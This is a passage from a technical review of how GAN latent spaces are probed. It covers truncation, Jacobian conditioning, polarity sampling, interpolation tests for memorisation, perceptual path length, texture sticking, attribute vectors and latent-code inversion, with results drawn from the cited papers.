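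Straight lines in W, however, can leave the region that the mapping network fills. Karras and colleagues drew lines between vectors that the network had produced and measured how quickly the image changed over short steps along them. The score averaged 195.9 near the ends of the lines and 234.0 over their whole length. For an older generator, with arcs in Z, the two scores were almost equal, at 415.3 and 412.0. These results fit the team's expectation that lines in W cross regions that no z maps to, but a faster change does not prove that the images there are worse.

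### Dead zones

White warned that even samples that match the prior may fall in "dead zones", parts of the latent space that correspond to nothing the model learned. He credited the evidence to Makhzani and colleagues, who had studied variational autoencoders. These models have an encoder, which turns images into codes, and a decoder, which learns to reconstruct the images from those codes. A penalty pushes the codes towards the prior but does not guarantee that they fill it, so a random code may fall where the decoder has had no training. As a safeguard, White stayed close to the codes of real images that the model had not seen in training. A plain GAN does not allow this because it has no encoder to produce those codes.

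A GAN does not have this mismatch either, because its generator trains on codes drawn directly from the prior. Every region with a noticeable share of the prior's probability therefore supplies codes, and the discriminator scores the results. Even so, a new code can be far from every code used in training. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN on faces for the equivalent of 25 million images. If the generator had received 25 million random codes, a new code would typically lie about 28 units from the nearest of them, which is more than its distance of 22.6 from the origin. The generator has to generalise to every new code, and it usually succeeds.

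In a GAN, "dead zone" could mean a set of codes that are almost never drawn from the prior, such as those near the centre. It could also mean a set of ordinary codes that produce bad images, but those images are part of the generated distribution and lower the model's precision. White remarks that latent spaces often have more dimensions than they need, so the term could also mean directions in which the code can move without changing the image.

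Brock and colleagues found some evidence for surplus dimensions. Their default code had 128 numbers, but reducing it to 32 hardly affected performance, and training still succeeded with eight. Their generator also received a class label, which supplied part of the information. A generator with a longer code may still use all of its numbers, even if a shorter code would be enough.

### What truncation does to a code

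Truncation is a deliberate departure from the training distribution. In BigGAN, each coordinate whose magnitude exceeds a threshold is redrawn until it falls within it. Every coordinate then has an ordinary value, but the code as a whole is unusually short. BigGAN's 120-number codes have a typical length of 11.0 without truncation, 9.6 at a threshold of 2, 5.9 at a threshold of 1, and 3.1 at a threshold of 0.5. A length of 5.9 is about seven standard deviations below the typical untruncated length.

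Brock and colleagues measured the effect on 128-pixel images with FID and the Inception Score, which rises when a classifier labels images confidently. Because the user chooses the class of each BigGAN image, the Inception Score does not fall when images within a class lack variety.

| Amount of truncation | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 98.8 |
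| Amount that gives the best FID | 7.7 | 126.5 |
| Amount that matches the Inception Score of real photographs | 9.6 | 166.3 |
| Amount that gives the highest Inception Score | 25 | 206 |

Mild truncation improved both FID and the Inception Score. With more truncation, variety fell and FID worsened, but the Inception Score rose well above that of real photographs. The classifier therefore labelled the most truncated images with more confidence than real ones, which does not mean they were more realistic.

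Sampling near the centre does not always give the best Inception Score. On JFT-300M, a much larger collection of photographs, the score usually peaked at a truncation setting between 0.5 and 1 rather than near zero. Brock and colleagues suspected that the greater variety within each label was part of the reason.

Brock and colleagues attributed the artefacts that truncation caused in some of their larger models to the difference between the truncated codes and those used in training. They tried to make the generator smoother by adding a penalty on each weight matrix W (not the latent space of the same name):

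$$R_\beta(W) = \beta\,\|W^\top W \odot (\mathbf{1}-I)\|_F^2$$

The matrix $W^\top W$ contains the dot products between the layer's filters. Multiplying it element by element by $\mathbf{1}-I$ removes each filter's product with itself, so the penalty discourages filters from resembling one another without limiting their size. Only 16% of models tolerated truncation without the penalty, compared with 60% with it. A model in the other 40% may still produce good images from codes of ordinary length, so the artefacts it produces under truncation are evidence only about how it handles unusually short codes.

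In StyleGAN, shrinking z would have no effect, so Karras and colleagues truncated in W:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the vectors that the mapping network produces, and ψ scales each vector's deviation from that average. At ψ = 1 the image does not change, and at ψ = 0 every code gives the average face. Negative values give an "anti-face", as Karras and colleagues called it, in which age, viewpoint, hair length, glasses and often gender switch to their opposites. Users can also truncate only the low-resolution layers, which leaves fine detail unaffected.

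Probably no z maps exactly to $\bar{w}$, the mean of the mapped codes. Yet Karras and colleagues found that $\bar{w}$ gave a similar face in every network they trained, and moving other codes towards it never seemed to cause artefacts. A code can therefore lie outside the training distribution and still give a good image.

### Where the output hardly changes

A generator can also use its ordinary codes inefficiently, by giving nearly the same image throughout a large region of latent space. Odena, Buckman and colleagues studied this kind of sensitivity in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* They calculated the singular values of the Jacobian at individual codes. Each singular value $\sigma_k$ belongs to a direction $v_k$ in latent space, and for a small step ε,

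$$\frac{\|G(z+\varepsilon v_k)-G(z)\|}{\varepsilon} \approx \sigma_k$$

When a singular value of the generator's Jacobian is near zero, moving the code in the corresponding direction hardly alters the image. The condition number, $\sigma_{\max}^2/\sigma_{\min}^2$, summarises the spread of the singular values. For a GAN learning MNIST digits, the logarithm of this number soon rose to between about 12 and 20, depending on the code. If these are natural logarithms, a small step in the most sensitive direction changed the image 400 to 22,000 times as much as an equal step in the least sensitive one.

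Odena and colleagues trained ten MNIST GANs that differed only in their random starting weights. In about half, the condition number rose early in training and stayed high, while in the others it rose and then fell. To look for missing modes, they drew 360 digits from each model, labelled them with a classifier and counted the rarest class. A perfect generator would produce about 36 examples of each digit. The models with high condition numbers often missed at least one digit entirely, while those with low condition numbers produced all ten digits almost equally often. The correlation between the logarithm of the condition number and the count of the rarest digit was −0.86. Because the ten models fell into roughly two groups, this correlation mainly reflects the difference between the groups.

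To test whether poor conditioning causes poor performance, they intervened during training. Their method, Jacobian clamping, passes each code z through the generator together with a slightly displaced copy z′, and calculates

$$Q = \frac{\|G(z)-G(z')\|}{\|z-z'\|}$$

The generator incurs a penalty when Q is above 20 or below 1. Odena and colleagues repeated the ten training runs on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 with this penalty. All the runs on MNIST and STL-10 did well, as did nine of the ten on CIFAR-10. In the run that failed, the condition number also stayed high. Clamping prevented bad runs but did not improve on the best runs without it.

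The experiment supports a causal role for the Jacobian, but not specifically for the condition number. A displacement in a random direction mixes all the singular values, so Q can stay between 1 and 20 while the smallest singular value is almost zero. Odena and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not penalise the condition number directly. The lower limit on Q also penalises a generator for producing nearly identical images from neighbouring codes, which might reduce mode collapse by itself.

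They also built a generator with a good condition number and severe mode collapse. Without a discriminator, they trained it to reproduce 10,000 digits from 10,000 fixed codes, and half of the digits were copies of the same 4. Given new random codes, it mostly produced that 4 or indistinct fours and nines. Its condition number was still better than those of the successful GANs. The condition number is a ratio of singular values, so it can be good even where the image barely changes in any direction. Finding a region of nearly constant output therefore requires checking the size of the singular values as well as their ratio.

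Brock and colleagues tried restraining the largest singular values of the weight matrices in BigGAN's generator. This kept those values from exploding, but training still collapsed, meaning that image quality suddenly dropped, which is different from mode collapse.

### Polarity sampling

The singular values also show how densely a generator packs its outputs. Where the generator stretches latent space, it spreads the same share of codes over a larger set of images, so each kind of image becomes rarer. Where it contracts latent space, similar images crowd together. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Polarity Sampling*, used this to favour dense or sparse outputs without retraining the generator. If the prior is uniform and no two codes give the same output, the density of an output is

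$$p_g(G(z)) \propto \frac{1}{s(z)}, \qquad s(z) = \prod_k \sigma_k(z)$$

Polarity sampling draws codes with probability proportional to $s(z)^\rho$, where ρ is the polarity. A negative ρ favours outputs in dense regions, and a positive ρ favours outputs in sparse ones. At ρ = 0, sampling is unchanged, and at ρ = 1, every output has the same density.

Suppose two regions of latent space are equally large, with s = 1 in region A and s = 4 in region B. Ordinary sampling takes half the codes from each. With ρ = −1, 80% of the codes come from A, and with ρ = 1, 80% are from B.

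Humayun and colleagues drew about 200,000 codes, computed the largest 30 to 100 singular values for each, and picked codes from this pool with the required probabilities. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) notes that collecting many rare images this way requires a large pool of codes and the Jacobian for each one.

Humayun and colleagues found that negative polarity raised precision and lowered recall, as truncation does, but usually lost less variety for the same precision. It also worked on the Progressive GAN, where truncation had a negligible effect, probably because shrinking the codes does little when they lie on a hypersphere, as that model's do. For a StyleGAN2 trained on churches, a polarity of 0.2 raised recall from 0.51 to 0.53, lowered precision from 0.60 to 0.57 and improved FID from 6.29 to 6.02. The best polarity differed in sign and size between models,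 so an investigator cannot assume in advance whether a generator lacks dense or sparse outputs.

Sampling with strongly negative polarity can show which images a generator produces most densely. Humayun and colleagues call these images the generator's modes, meaning peaks in its density rather than kinds of training data. BigGAN's densest images showed the distinctive features of a class with little background, and those of a StyleGAN3 trained on animal faces showed young animals with smooth fur. To test whether dense outputs were copies of training images, Humayun and colleagues compared samples at polarities of −5 and 1. The distance to the nearest training images hardly differed for StyleGAN2's churches, but a variational autoencoder's samples were much closer to the training images at −5.

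Smooth fur and plain backgrounds may appear among the densest outputs only because the generator's Jacobian in pixel space is small for them. An investigator can reduce this dependence on pixels by calculating the singular values for the features of an image-recognition network instead, an option that Humayun and colleagues also used.

The formula is less reliable for detecting mode collapse. It assumes that every code gives a different output, but a generator may produce almost the same face from many separate regions of latent space. Because the formula is applied to each region separately, it could miss that face's high total probability. The formula also assumes a uniform prior. Under a 120-dimensional Gaussian prior, even codes of ordinary length differ in density by factors of thousands, and s(z) does not include these differences.

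Dense outputs also show what the generator tends to produce, which may not be what is common in the data. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), the two match for a GAN trained on points in a plane. The paper also cautions that MaGNET, a related sampling method, assumes the generator has learned a good approximation of the data.

### Checking the code behind a bad image

When a generator produces a bad image, the first thing to check is how probable its code was under the prior. The code's length is a better guide to this than its Gaussian density, which is misleading. In 512 dimensions, the density is about $10^{111}$ times higher at the zero vector than at a typical code, but random codes never come close to zero. A code from a Gaussian prior in d dimensions is suspect if its length differs from √d by more than about 2, which is roughly three standard deviations.

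A code of ordinary length can still be atypical. A code with 10 in one coordinate and zero in the other 99 has the ordinary length of 10, but a random code has practically no chance of containing so large a number. Codes found by optimisation need particular care because the search may have exploited such combinations. In StyleGAN, the things to check are whether some z maps to w, whether every layer received the same w, and whether truncation was applied.

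A bad image from an improbable code shows only that the generator can fail on inputs of that kind. If the code was drawn at random from the prior, the image is part of the generated distribution, and drawing more codes will show how common the defect is. A defect in 30 of 1,000 random samples affects about 3% of the model's output, while one that appears only halfway along straight lines between codes affects almost none of it.

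## Following paths and directions through latent space

A path is a series of nearby codes, and the images along it show how a generator's output changes with the code. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced DCGAN and followed paths through its latent space. They trained it on about three million photographs of bedrooms, drew nine random codes, and generated images from points between them. Every image looked plausibly like a bedroom. On one path, a room without a window gradually gained a giant one. On another, what seemed to be a television turned into a window.

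Radford and colleagues suggested that sharp transitions on such a path are a sign of memorisation. They also argued that if objects appear and disappear along the path, the model has learned a useful representation of the scene. Later researchers relied on the converse of the first claim, taking smooth transitions to show that a model has not memorised its training data. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) cites the test and reports smooth paths for digits and faces. *GANspection* (2019) treats two smooth interpolations as some evidence that a DCGAN had not just memorised its training images, although the images it generated were poor.

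### Why smooth paths do not rule out memorisation

Because a generator is continuous, every path looks smooth if the steps are small enough, whatever the network has learned. Suppose that a generator has stored two training photographs, A and B, and blends them according to a single latent number z:

$$G(z) = \left(1-\Phi(z/s)\right)A + \Phi(z/s)\,B$$

Here Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x, and s sets the width of the transition. With s = 0.01, about 99% of random samples are practically copies of one of the two photographs, and ten frames between z = −1 and z = 1 show a sudden jump. With s = 1, the same ten frames show a gradual change. The second generator passes the test, though it contains only the same two photographs.

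A viewer might recognise the blend as a double exposure. A generator that had stored thousands of photographs could avoid this by placing similar ones close together in latent space. A path would then run through stored images that differ only slightly, like the frames of a film.

Sharp transitions are weak evidence too, since a generator that covers well-separated modes has to change quickly between them to avoid producing many blends.

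Radford and colleagues had better evidence against memorisation in their bedroom model. They removed about 275,000 near-duplicates from the training set and showed samples from a model trained for only one pass through the data, with a small learning rate, which they thought made memorisation unlikely. To find out whether smooth paths add to this evidence, an experimenter could run the interpolation test on a generator known to have memorised its data, such as the one that Odena and colleagues trained to reproduce 10,000 digits from fixed codes. If its paths were also smooth, the test could not detect memorisation. A more direct test is to search for codes that reproduce the training images.

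### Smooth paths through a battery electrode

Gayon-Lombardo, Mosser and colleagues (2020) used the interpolation test in *Pores for Thought* on GANs that generate the internal structure of electrodes. They trained one network on a three-dimensional scan of a lithium-ion battery cathode and another on a scan of a fuel-cell anode. Each generated sample is a cube of 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per side. As they moved in a straight line between two random codes, the generated structure changed smoothly. They concluded that the generator had learned meaningful features rather than memorising its training data.

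The way Gayon-Lombardo and colleagues prepared their data makes this inference especially weak. The cathode scan measures 253 × 252 × 252 voxels, which fits only 27 non-overlapping cubes of the required size. They obtained 13,824 training cubes by moving a window eight voxels at a time, so neighbouring cubes share seven-eighths of their volume. A generator that had memorised the entire scan could therefore produce a smooth path by sliding the window through it.

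Their measurements also show that the generated cubes lack variety. On average, pores filled 50% of the volume in real cathode cubes and 49% in generated ones, but the standard deviation was 6 percentage points for the real cubes and 1 for the generated ones. Gayon-Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge this as moderate mode collapse. A generator that replayed the whole scan evenly would have matched the real variation, so the narrow spread is evidence against that, but the generator could still have replayed part of the scan.

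The path does support their smaller claim that there was no total mode collapse, because if its two ends differ, the generator produces more than one output. But their supplement describes total mode collapse as a generator memorising the training set and producing the same image every time, which are separate faults. A generator can repeat one image that isn't in the training set, or it can reproduce thousands of different training images. To look for copies in the cathode model, an investigator could compare each generated cube with the scan at all of the roughly 6.8 million positions that a 64-voxel cube can occupy.

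### Perceptual path length

Karras and colleagues wanted a number for what viewers had judged by eye. They had noticed that features absent from both ends of a path may appear in the middle, which they took as a sign that the latent space mixes up different attributes. Their measure, perceptual path length, is defined in W as

$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\Big(g(w_t),\, g(w_{t+\epsilon})\Big)\right], \qquad w_t = (1-t)\,f(z_1) + t\,f(z_2)$$

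where f is the mapping network, g is the synthesis network, and t is a random position between 0 and 1. The step ε is 0.0001 of the path. The distance d compares the two images' activations in VGG16, an image classifier, using weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. Karras and colleagues averaged over 100,000 random choices. In Z they used spherical interpolation instead of a straight line.

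Because d is a squared distance, the formula gives the average squared speed at which the image changes, not a length. Suppose two paths have the same total visible change, but it is spread evenly along the first and confined to 1% of the second, where the image changes 100 times as fast. The second path scores 100 times higher, since 0.01 × 100² = 100. The measure is therefore very sensitive to short, abrupt changes.

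The score depends on where the codes lie as well as on the images. Karras and colleagues added an eight-layer mapping network to an older generator and measured 896.2 in Z and 324.5 in W, even though the generator produces the same images from either space. *OOGAN* (2019) also points out that a low score does not show whether a path changes one attribute or several at once, and that a path on which nothing changes gets the best possible score, so a generator with total mode collapse would score zero.

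Within a single model, path length can still help to find bad images. According to *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs* (2022), path length correlates well with image quality, as it is low when both neighbouring images are good and high when either is bad. The explanation may be the same as for Jacobian rejection, which is that the output often changes quickly in the narrow regions between good images.

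The relation can reverse between models or between stages of training. Later in StyleGAN's training, FID continued to improve while path length slowly rose. Karras and colleagues concluded that there was a trade-off between better FID and a less entangled latent space, and wondered whether it was avoidable.

StyleGAN2 uses a related quantity in training. Its path length regularisation, described in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), encourages every step of a given size in W to change the image by the same, nonzero amount. Requiring a nonzero change prevents the generator from satisfying the penalty by producing the same image every time. The penalty made path lengths more uniform across images, but there seemed to be a trade-off with FID on datasets less structured than the FFHQ faces.

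### Texture sticking

Some defects are visible only across a sequence of images. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe one that they call texture sticking. As the latent code moves along a path, the outline of a StyleGAN2 face or animal shifts across the frame, but much of the fine detail, such as fur or hair, stays at the same pixel coordinates. Each frame looks realistic, but the animation shows that the texture isn't attached to the object.

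Karras and colleagues found two ways to show the defect in a still picture. First, they averaged the images from many codes close to a central code. If detail moves with the object, the average is uniformly blurry, but the fur in StyleGAN2's averages was too sharp. Second, they took the same short vertical strip of pixels from every frame and placed the strips side by side. Moving hairs trace wavy lines, while stuck hairs leave horizontal streaks.

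"Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks", the paper that introduced StyleGAN3, explains that texture sticks to pixel coordinates because information about pixel positions leaks into the network. For example, if a layer enlarges a 4×4 grid to 8×8 by repeating each value, later layers can distinguish odd pixels from even ones. Several such layers let the network compute absolute coordinates and attach texture to them. Image borders and StyleGAN's per-pixel noise also leak positions. StyleGAN3 removes the noise, works on a canvas slightly larger than the image, and filters out the spurious high frequencies introduced by enlarging the grid and applying nonlinear functions.

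To measure the result, Karras and colleagues shifted the features at the network's input and checked whether the image shifted by the same amount. On unaligned 1024-pixel faces, the score rose from 15.9 decibels for a version of StyleGAN2 to 61.7 for StyleGAN3, a reduction in mean squared error by a factor of about 38,000. FID hardly changed, from 3.79 to 3.67. It compares collections of separate images, so even millions of samples would not have exposed the problem. The discriminator also judged separate images, so training did not directly penalize the problem.

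In principle, a smoothness penalty does not stop textures from sticking in place. Karras and colleagues note that path length regularisation penalises changes in the image, and a texture that stays put changes fewer pixels than one that moves. When they restored the penalty in StyleGAN3, however, the shift score improved from 63.0 to 68.4 decibels on 256-pixel faces, while FID worsened from 4.62 to 5.00. They suspected that the images had become slightly blurrier. The teeth in StyleGAN3's faces also still failed to move correctly when the head turned.

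### Adding and subtracting codes

A path between two random codes usually changes many attributes at once. To change only one, an investigator needs a latent direction, a vector that has roughly the same effect wherever it is added. Radford and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". With faces, the calculation might be

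$$y = \bar z_{\text{smiling women}} - \bar z_{\text{neutral women}} + \bar z_{\text{neutral men}}$$

where each $\bar z$ is an average of codes, and G(y) should be a smiling man. With one example of each kind, the results were unstable. Averaging three examples of each kind gave consistent images that followed the arithmetic. Adding a little random noise to y produced further faces of the same kind. The same arithmetic on pixels gave noisy overlaps, because the faces did not line up.

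Averaging reduces the influence of any one face's peculiarities, but it also shortens the resulting code. If the examples were independent random codes, adding and subtracting three of them would give a result about 1.73 times the ordinary length, with about a third of its coordinates outside the range of DCGAN's uniform prior. Using averages of three examples instead would give a result of ordinary length, with only about 8% of its coordinates outside that range. Some of the instability with single examples may therefore have come from feeding the generator codes it never received in training. Shrinking the single-example results to the ordinary length and generating the images again would test this.

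Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from averages of four faces looking left and four looking right. Moving random codes along this vector reliably changed the pose of the generated faces. This is stronger evidence of a general direction than the arithmetic, because the vector worked on faces that weren't used to define it.

### A smile vector that changed gender

The same calculation can use thousands of examples if the images are labelled and an encoder turns them into codes. White subtracted the average code of unsmiling faces in CelebA from the average code of smiling ones. When he used this smile vector to remove smiles, the faces also became more masculine.

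White attributed this to the labels, since women in CelebA are more often smiling than men. His text puts the figures at 58% of women and 42% of men. Those are actually the shares of women and men in the whole dataset, and his own table gives smiling rates of about 53% and 40%:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 31% | 17% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 27% | 25% | 52% |

Women therefore make up 65% of the smiling faces and 52% of the unsmiling ones. Suppose that smiling adds a vector S to a face's code, and that the average woman's code differs from the average man's by a vector F. The difference between the two group averages is then

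$$v = S + (0.65 - 0.52)\,F = S + 0.13\,F$$

so subtracting v removes the smile and moves the face 13% of the way from the average woman to the average man. A user who subtracts three times the vector for a stronger effect moves it 38% of the way.

White corrected this by repeating examples until the labels were balanced. If women make up the same share of both groups, the F term disappears. In his example, the corrected vector removed the smile without changing the gender. He demonstrated this on a variational autoencoder, not a GAN, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose codes can be averaged this way.

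Balancing the examples helps show whether a correlation comes from the probe or the model. The side effect vanished when only the examples changed, so the model could represent a smile separately from gender, though a viewer might have concluded otherwise before the balancing. If the side effect had persisted, the model might have been responsible, but so might a third, unlabelled attribute, whose influence balancing two labels can't remove.

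How often two attributes occur together in a generator's output does not determine whether a step in latent space must change both. A generator that matches CelebA should produce smiling women more often than smiling men, because CelebA contains more of them. An investigator can measure this by labelling random samples. The generator may still have a direction that changes the smile without changing gender.

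White also balanced smiling against having an open mouth, two attributes that are physically linked. Three-quarters of the smiling faces had open mouths, compared with under a quarter of the others. Balancing gave two vectors that he could apply separately, so the method also works when the correlation exists in real faces rather than only in the sample.

Labels can introduce a correlation. White tried to sharpen blurry reconstructions with a vector based on CelebA's blur label, but it also made the images brighter. He concluded that people tend to label dark photographs as blurry. CelebA has no brightness label, so he could not balance the two attributes. Instead, he blurred a large set of training images with a filter, encoded both versions, and subtracted one average encoding from the other. The images in each pair differed only in blur, and the new vector reduced blur without brightening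 the images.

White tested his attribute vectors by using them as classifiers. He took the dot product of a face's latent code with an attribute vector and predicted the attribute if the result exceeded a threshold. With a GAN that had an encoder, the predictions matched 84% of labels on average across 40 attributes. The average makes the method look better than it is, because always answering "not bald" would also be right for nearly every face. For smiling, which is almost evenly split, accuracy was 68% with the GAN and 87% with the variational autoencoder. The GAN's lower score could be due to a poor direction or an encoder that failed to record the smile.

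### Hyperplanes, principal components and curves

A plain GAN has no encoder to map images to codes, but an investigator can generate images from known codes and label them with a classifier. InterFaceGAN (2020) does this for the progressive GAN and StyleGAN. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (Vali and Bäckström, 2024) describes the method as fitting a support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separates codes with an attribute from codes without it. The latent direction for that attribute is perpendicular to the boundary.

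Karras and colleagues had already used such boundaries to compare latent spaces. They generated 200,000 faces, labelled them with classifiers for the 40 CelebA attributes, and discarded the half about which the classifier was least confident. They then fitted a boundary for each attribute and calculated

$$\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\right)$$

where $X_i$ is the side of the boundary on which a code lies, $Y_i$ is the classifier's label, and H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the side is known. A perfect score is 1. StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W, compared with 10.78 for an older generator in Z. When they gave the older generator a mapping network, it scored 170.29 in Z but 6.52 in W, so its attributes had become much easier to separate in the new space and much harder in the old one. These scores describe clear cases only, because the ambiguous faces had been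 discarded.

GANSpace (2020) finds directions without labels, so unlike supervised methods, it isn't limited to attributes that someone thought to label. It applies principal component analysis to codes in W or to activations in an early layer, and takes the directions in which they vary most. For StyleGAN2 faces, the first two directions mainly change gender and head rotation. The method would be useless on a standard Gaussian Z, where every direction has equal variance. A direction with high variance may also have little visible effect, and the user has to look at the images to find out what each direction does.

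In *Exploring Drusen Type and Appearance using Interpretable GANs*, Muth, Morelle and colleagues (2024) mention a side effect revealed by GANSpace, in which a direction that added make-up changed images of women a lot but images of men only a little. The direction was found without labelling any faces, so unbalanced labels cannot explain the difference. It more likely reflects what the generator learned from its training data.

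Vali and Bäckström replace the separate directions with one connected curve. The curve consists of straight lines between a series of points $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_N$ in latent space. In each training step, their program picks a random position on every line, finds the one closest to a given code x,

$$\hat x = (1-\lambda)\,c_j + \lambda\,c_{j+1}$$

and moves the points to reduce the squared distance between x and $\hat x$. Here λ is the random position, between 0 and 1. Because any position on a line may have to stand in for a real code, training pulls the whole line into regions that the generator uses. The program starts with four points and repeatedly doubles their number.

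The user looks once through the images generated from the points, in order, and sees which attributes change between neighbours. Each line can then serve as a direction. With only four points in the W space of a StyleGAN2 face model, the lines corresponded to gender and rotation, as GANSpace's first two components do. Vali and Bäckström explain that both methods follow the directions of greatest variance. They report that their directions outperform those of GANSpace and two other unsupervised methods. Their method reduces the search, but a person must still interpret the images.

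### When a path leaves the prior

Following a direction far enough leads to codes unlike those used in training. Muth and colleagues trained DCGAN and StyleGAN2 models on retinal scans showing drusen, deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration, and compared three unsupervised methods of finding paths, one straight and two curved. To warn when a path had gone too far, they placed a coloured bar above each image, based on a chi-square test of the code's squared length, which follows a chi-square distribution for Gaussian codes. The bar is green when the p-value is above 0.05 and shifts towards red as it falls.

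All the straight paths left the region that the prior supports, as any straight path will if it is long enough. If a code of typical length √d moves a distance t at right angles to itself, its squared length becomes d + t². The DCGAN had 20 latent numbers, for which the 5% limit on squared length is 31.4, so the code passes that limit after about 3.4 units. A curved path can stay within it.

The bar was much less successful at identifying bad images. Muth and colleagues examined paths that contained implausible images, such as blurs without any retinal layers, and found that about half never left the supported region. The rest left it only slightly, with p-values around 0.01. A green bar therefore does not guarantee that an image is plausible, which is expected because some of the generator's random samples are also bad. For StyleGAN2, a red bar also means little, because the test measures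 the length of z, which that network ignores.

Drusen grew or merged along many of the paths, as they do in patients followed over time. But the training scans were not follow-up scans, and a path only arranges possible images in a smooth order. A generator that had learned the range of drusen sizes could show a small deposit growing even if real deposits never grew. Muth and colleagues recognise that testing their paths as models of disease would require repeated scans of the same patients.

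### Gloss in painted objects

Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026), in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, addressed a confound like White's before training their main model. They wanted to know whether StyleGAN2 would represent a painted object's glossiness separately from the painting style. In an existing dataset, artists had painted a different reference sphere for each level of gloss, so the brushstrokes varied with the gloss. In a preliminary experiment, the model showed signs of grouping images by their strokes. A direction found in that model could have seemed to control gloss while actually changing the brushwork.

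To remove the confound, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues extracted the brushstrokes from the least glossy sphere in each style and applied the same strokes to computer-rendered spheres at seven levels of gloss. They used these spheres to generate a new dataset of 10,080 images, one for each combination of three styles, 20 shapes, four lighting conditions, seven gloss levels and six colours. In this dataset, no attribute was more common at one gloss level than at another.

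They trained StyleGAN2 on the images without labels, then trained a separate encoder to give each image a code in W+, with one vector for each of 16 layers. A linear model predicted gloss from the layer 6 vector. On images not used to fit the model, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true levels, where 1 is a perfect match in order. Leaving out whole shapes or styles, rather than individual images, would be a harder test, since near-identical objects may otherwise appear in both the fitting and test sets.

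Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they measured how much information each layer's vectors carried about gloss, and subtracted the amount they found after shuffling the gloss labels. In the second, they fitted a model to all 16 layers and shuffled the vectors of one layer at a time. Shuffling layer 6 worsened predictions of gloss the most. Layer 8 held most of the information about style, and layers 9 to 15 held the information about colour.

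These tests show where gloss can be read from the encoder's codes, but the generator may use it elsewhere. The evidence about the generator comes from changing the codes: new vectors for the middle layers altered gloss and style, while new vectors for earlier layers altered shape and lighting. This does not show whether the generator represents gloss separately from other properties. Perceptual path length did not show this either. The score stayed between 54.0 and 55.2 for models trained on two, three and five styles, and all of them had been trained with a penalty for uneven paths.

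## Searching for the latent code of a real image

Random samples and latent paths show only what a generator does make. If 10,000 random church images contain no fence, the rule of three shows that fences appear in less than about 0.03% of the output, but not that the generator cannot make one. Inversion starts with a real image, such as a photograph of a church behind a fence, and searches latent space for a code whose output matches it. If the search finds a permitted code, the generator can produce the photograph. If not, comparing the photograph with the closest output may show what the generator leaves out.

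Finding a code that reproduces the image is much stronger evidence about what the generator can produce than failing to find one. Anyone can check a match by feeding the code to the generator and comparing the output with the real image. A poor match could mean that no suitable code exists or that the search missed one.

### The optimisation problem and its local minima

For a photograph x, the aim is to find

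$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|^2$$

The usual procedure starts from a random code, generates its image and measures the squared difference from the real image. Backpropagation through the generator, whose weights stay fixed, gives the small change in the code that would reduce the difference fastest. The program makes that change and repeats the process, often hundreds or thousands of times.

In *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, Lipton and Tripathi (2017) tried this on images generated by a DCGAN, so an exact solution was sure to exist. When a coordinate left the prior's range of −1 to 1, they redrew it at random inside the range, because a coordinate set to the boundary can get stuck there. They recovered every code, according to *Gradient-based deterministic inversion of geophysical data with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). That paper tried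 a similar search on a different GAN with a tenth as many steps, and only some of its runs succeeded. For one of the two test images, runs that reproduced the image were less successful at recovering its original code. This doesn't matter for diagnosis, because any permitted code that produces the image proves that the generator can make it.

Searches fail because the error has local minima, which are codes that no small change improves even though a better code exists elsewhere. Suppose that a generator draws one white bar on a black background, and the code sets only the bar's position. The target has a grey bar of brightness 0.6 on the left and a white bar of brightness 1 on the right. The squared error per pixel of bar is 0.4² + 1² = 1.16 when the generated bar lies on the grey bar, 0.6² = 0.36 when it lies on the white bar, and 1² + 0.6² + 1² = 2.36 when it lies in the empty space between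 them. Gradient descent that starts on the grey bar stays there, because it would have to pass through worse matches to reach the white one.

*Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) attributes such failures to unlucky starting points, and the simplest remedy is to repeat the search from different ones. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) searched for the codes of face photographs that one GAN had been trained on. They found a plausible match for 68% of the photographs with one start per image, and for 98% with ten. If every start had an independent 68% chance of success, all ten would fail for only about one image in 90,000. The remaining 2% therefore suggest that some photographs are much harder to match than others.

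An encoder can supply a better starting point. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) describes how to train a network E to predict a random code z from the generated image G(z). For a new photograph x, E(x) gives a guess in a single pass, which optimisation can refine. But if the encoder has trained only on generated images, its guess may be poor for a photograph containing something the generator rarely makes.

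The search method also affects the result. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) introduced an algorithm that reconstructed images from trained GANs better than gradient descent did. Both methods used the same generators, so at least part of gradient descent's error came from the search.

### Missing laces and missing profiles

Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, used inversion to find out what GANs had failed to learn. They avoided encoders, because an encoder can overfit and its errors would then look like the generator's. They also compared pixels instead of features from a pretrained classifier, so that what the classifier had learned would not affect the test. To keep codes plausible under the prior, they added a penalty of −β log P(z) to the reconstruction error, usually with β = 0.01. For a Gaussian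 prior, this pulls the code towards the zero vector, although random codes do not lie near it. They found that the penalty did not always improve the match but helped to produce images that looked like shoes.

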